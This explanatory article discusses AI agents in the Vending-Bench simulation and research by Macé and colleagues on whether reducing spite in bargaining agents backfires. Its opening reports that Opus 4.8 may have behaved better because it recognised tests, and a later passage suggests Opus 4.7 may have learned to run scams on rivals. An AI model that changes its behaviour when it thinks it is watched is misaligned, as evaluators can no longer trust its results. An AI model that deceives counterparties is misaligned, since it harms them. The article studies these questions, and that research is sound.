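Opus 4.8 might also have behaved better because it suspected it was being tested. In separate tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute, it told real tasks from artificial copies 79 percent of the time, versus 68 percent for Opus 4.7. Andon Labs saw it reason about what punishments the simulation might contain. Anthropic tried suppressing the model's internal signs of recognising a test and found only modest changes in behaviour. This makes the explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out for Vending-Bench.

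A proper experiment would train four versions of one model: with both kinds of training, with neither, and with each alone. Researchers could then compare how often each version cheats its rivals and how much it loses when rivals cheat. Training each version several times would show how much the results vary by chance, though this would be very expensive for a model of commercial size.

Later results suggest that a model can earn a high income without lying. GPT-6 Astra never lied and earned an average of $15,515, the highest Andon Labs had recorded by September 2026. Training can teach an agent to recognise scams without teaching it to run them, though Opus 4.7's training may have taught it both.

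### Are less spiteful agents easier to exploit?

Macé and colleagues consider how reducing spite could backfire. A reputation for spite can win an agent concessions, so if an AI system that shares human values seems less spiteful, competitors that don't share those values may offer it worse deals.

Macé and colleagues reply that competitors probably won't react much, because they may not know what shaped the system's preferences or may have committed to a bargaining strategy before anyone made the change. The researchers also expect the remedies to matter most when developers have failed to give a system the values they intended. In that case the system that gets worse deals is misaligned, so this particular harm to human interests doesn't arise. They conclude that reducing spite is moderately more likely to do good than harm.

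The argument from ignorance seems weakest for commercial models. Anthropic announced that Opus 4.8 was easier to scam and worse at negotiating than its predecessor. Anyone who expects to bargain with a widely available model can also practise on it thousands of times first, and could learn how it responds to threats without knowing anything about how its developer trained it.

But Opus 4.8's losses to fraud are poor evidence for the objection. A dishonest supplier needs to believe only that a customer will pay, not that the customer is free of spite. Checking a supplier's prices and refusing to pay would have prevented the losses without harming anyone.

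Researchers could test the objection by having agents bargain with two versions of a model, one trained to be less spiteful, and varying whether the agents know which version they face. Suppose the less spiteful version gets $45 of every $100 when the agents don't know and $35 when they do, while the original gets $45 either way. Being known as less spiteful would then cost it $10. Researchers could next give the less spiteful version a limited power to punish broken agreements and measure how much of that $10 it recovers without acting out of spite.
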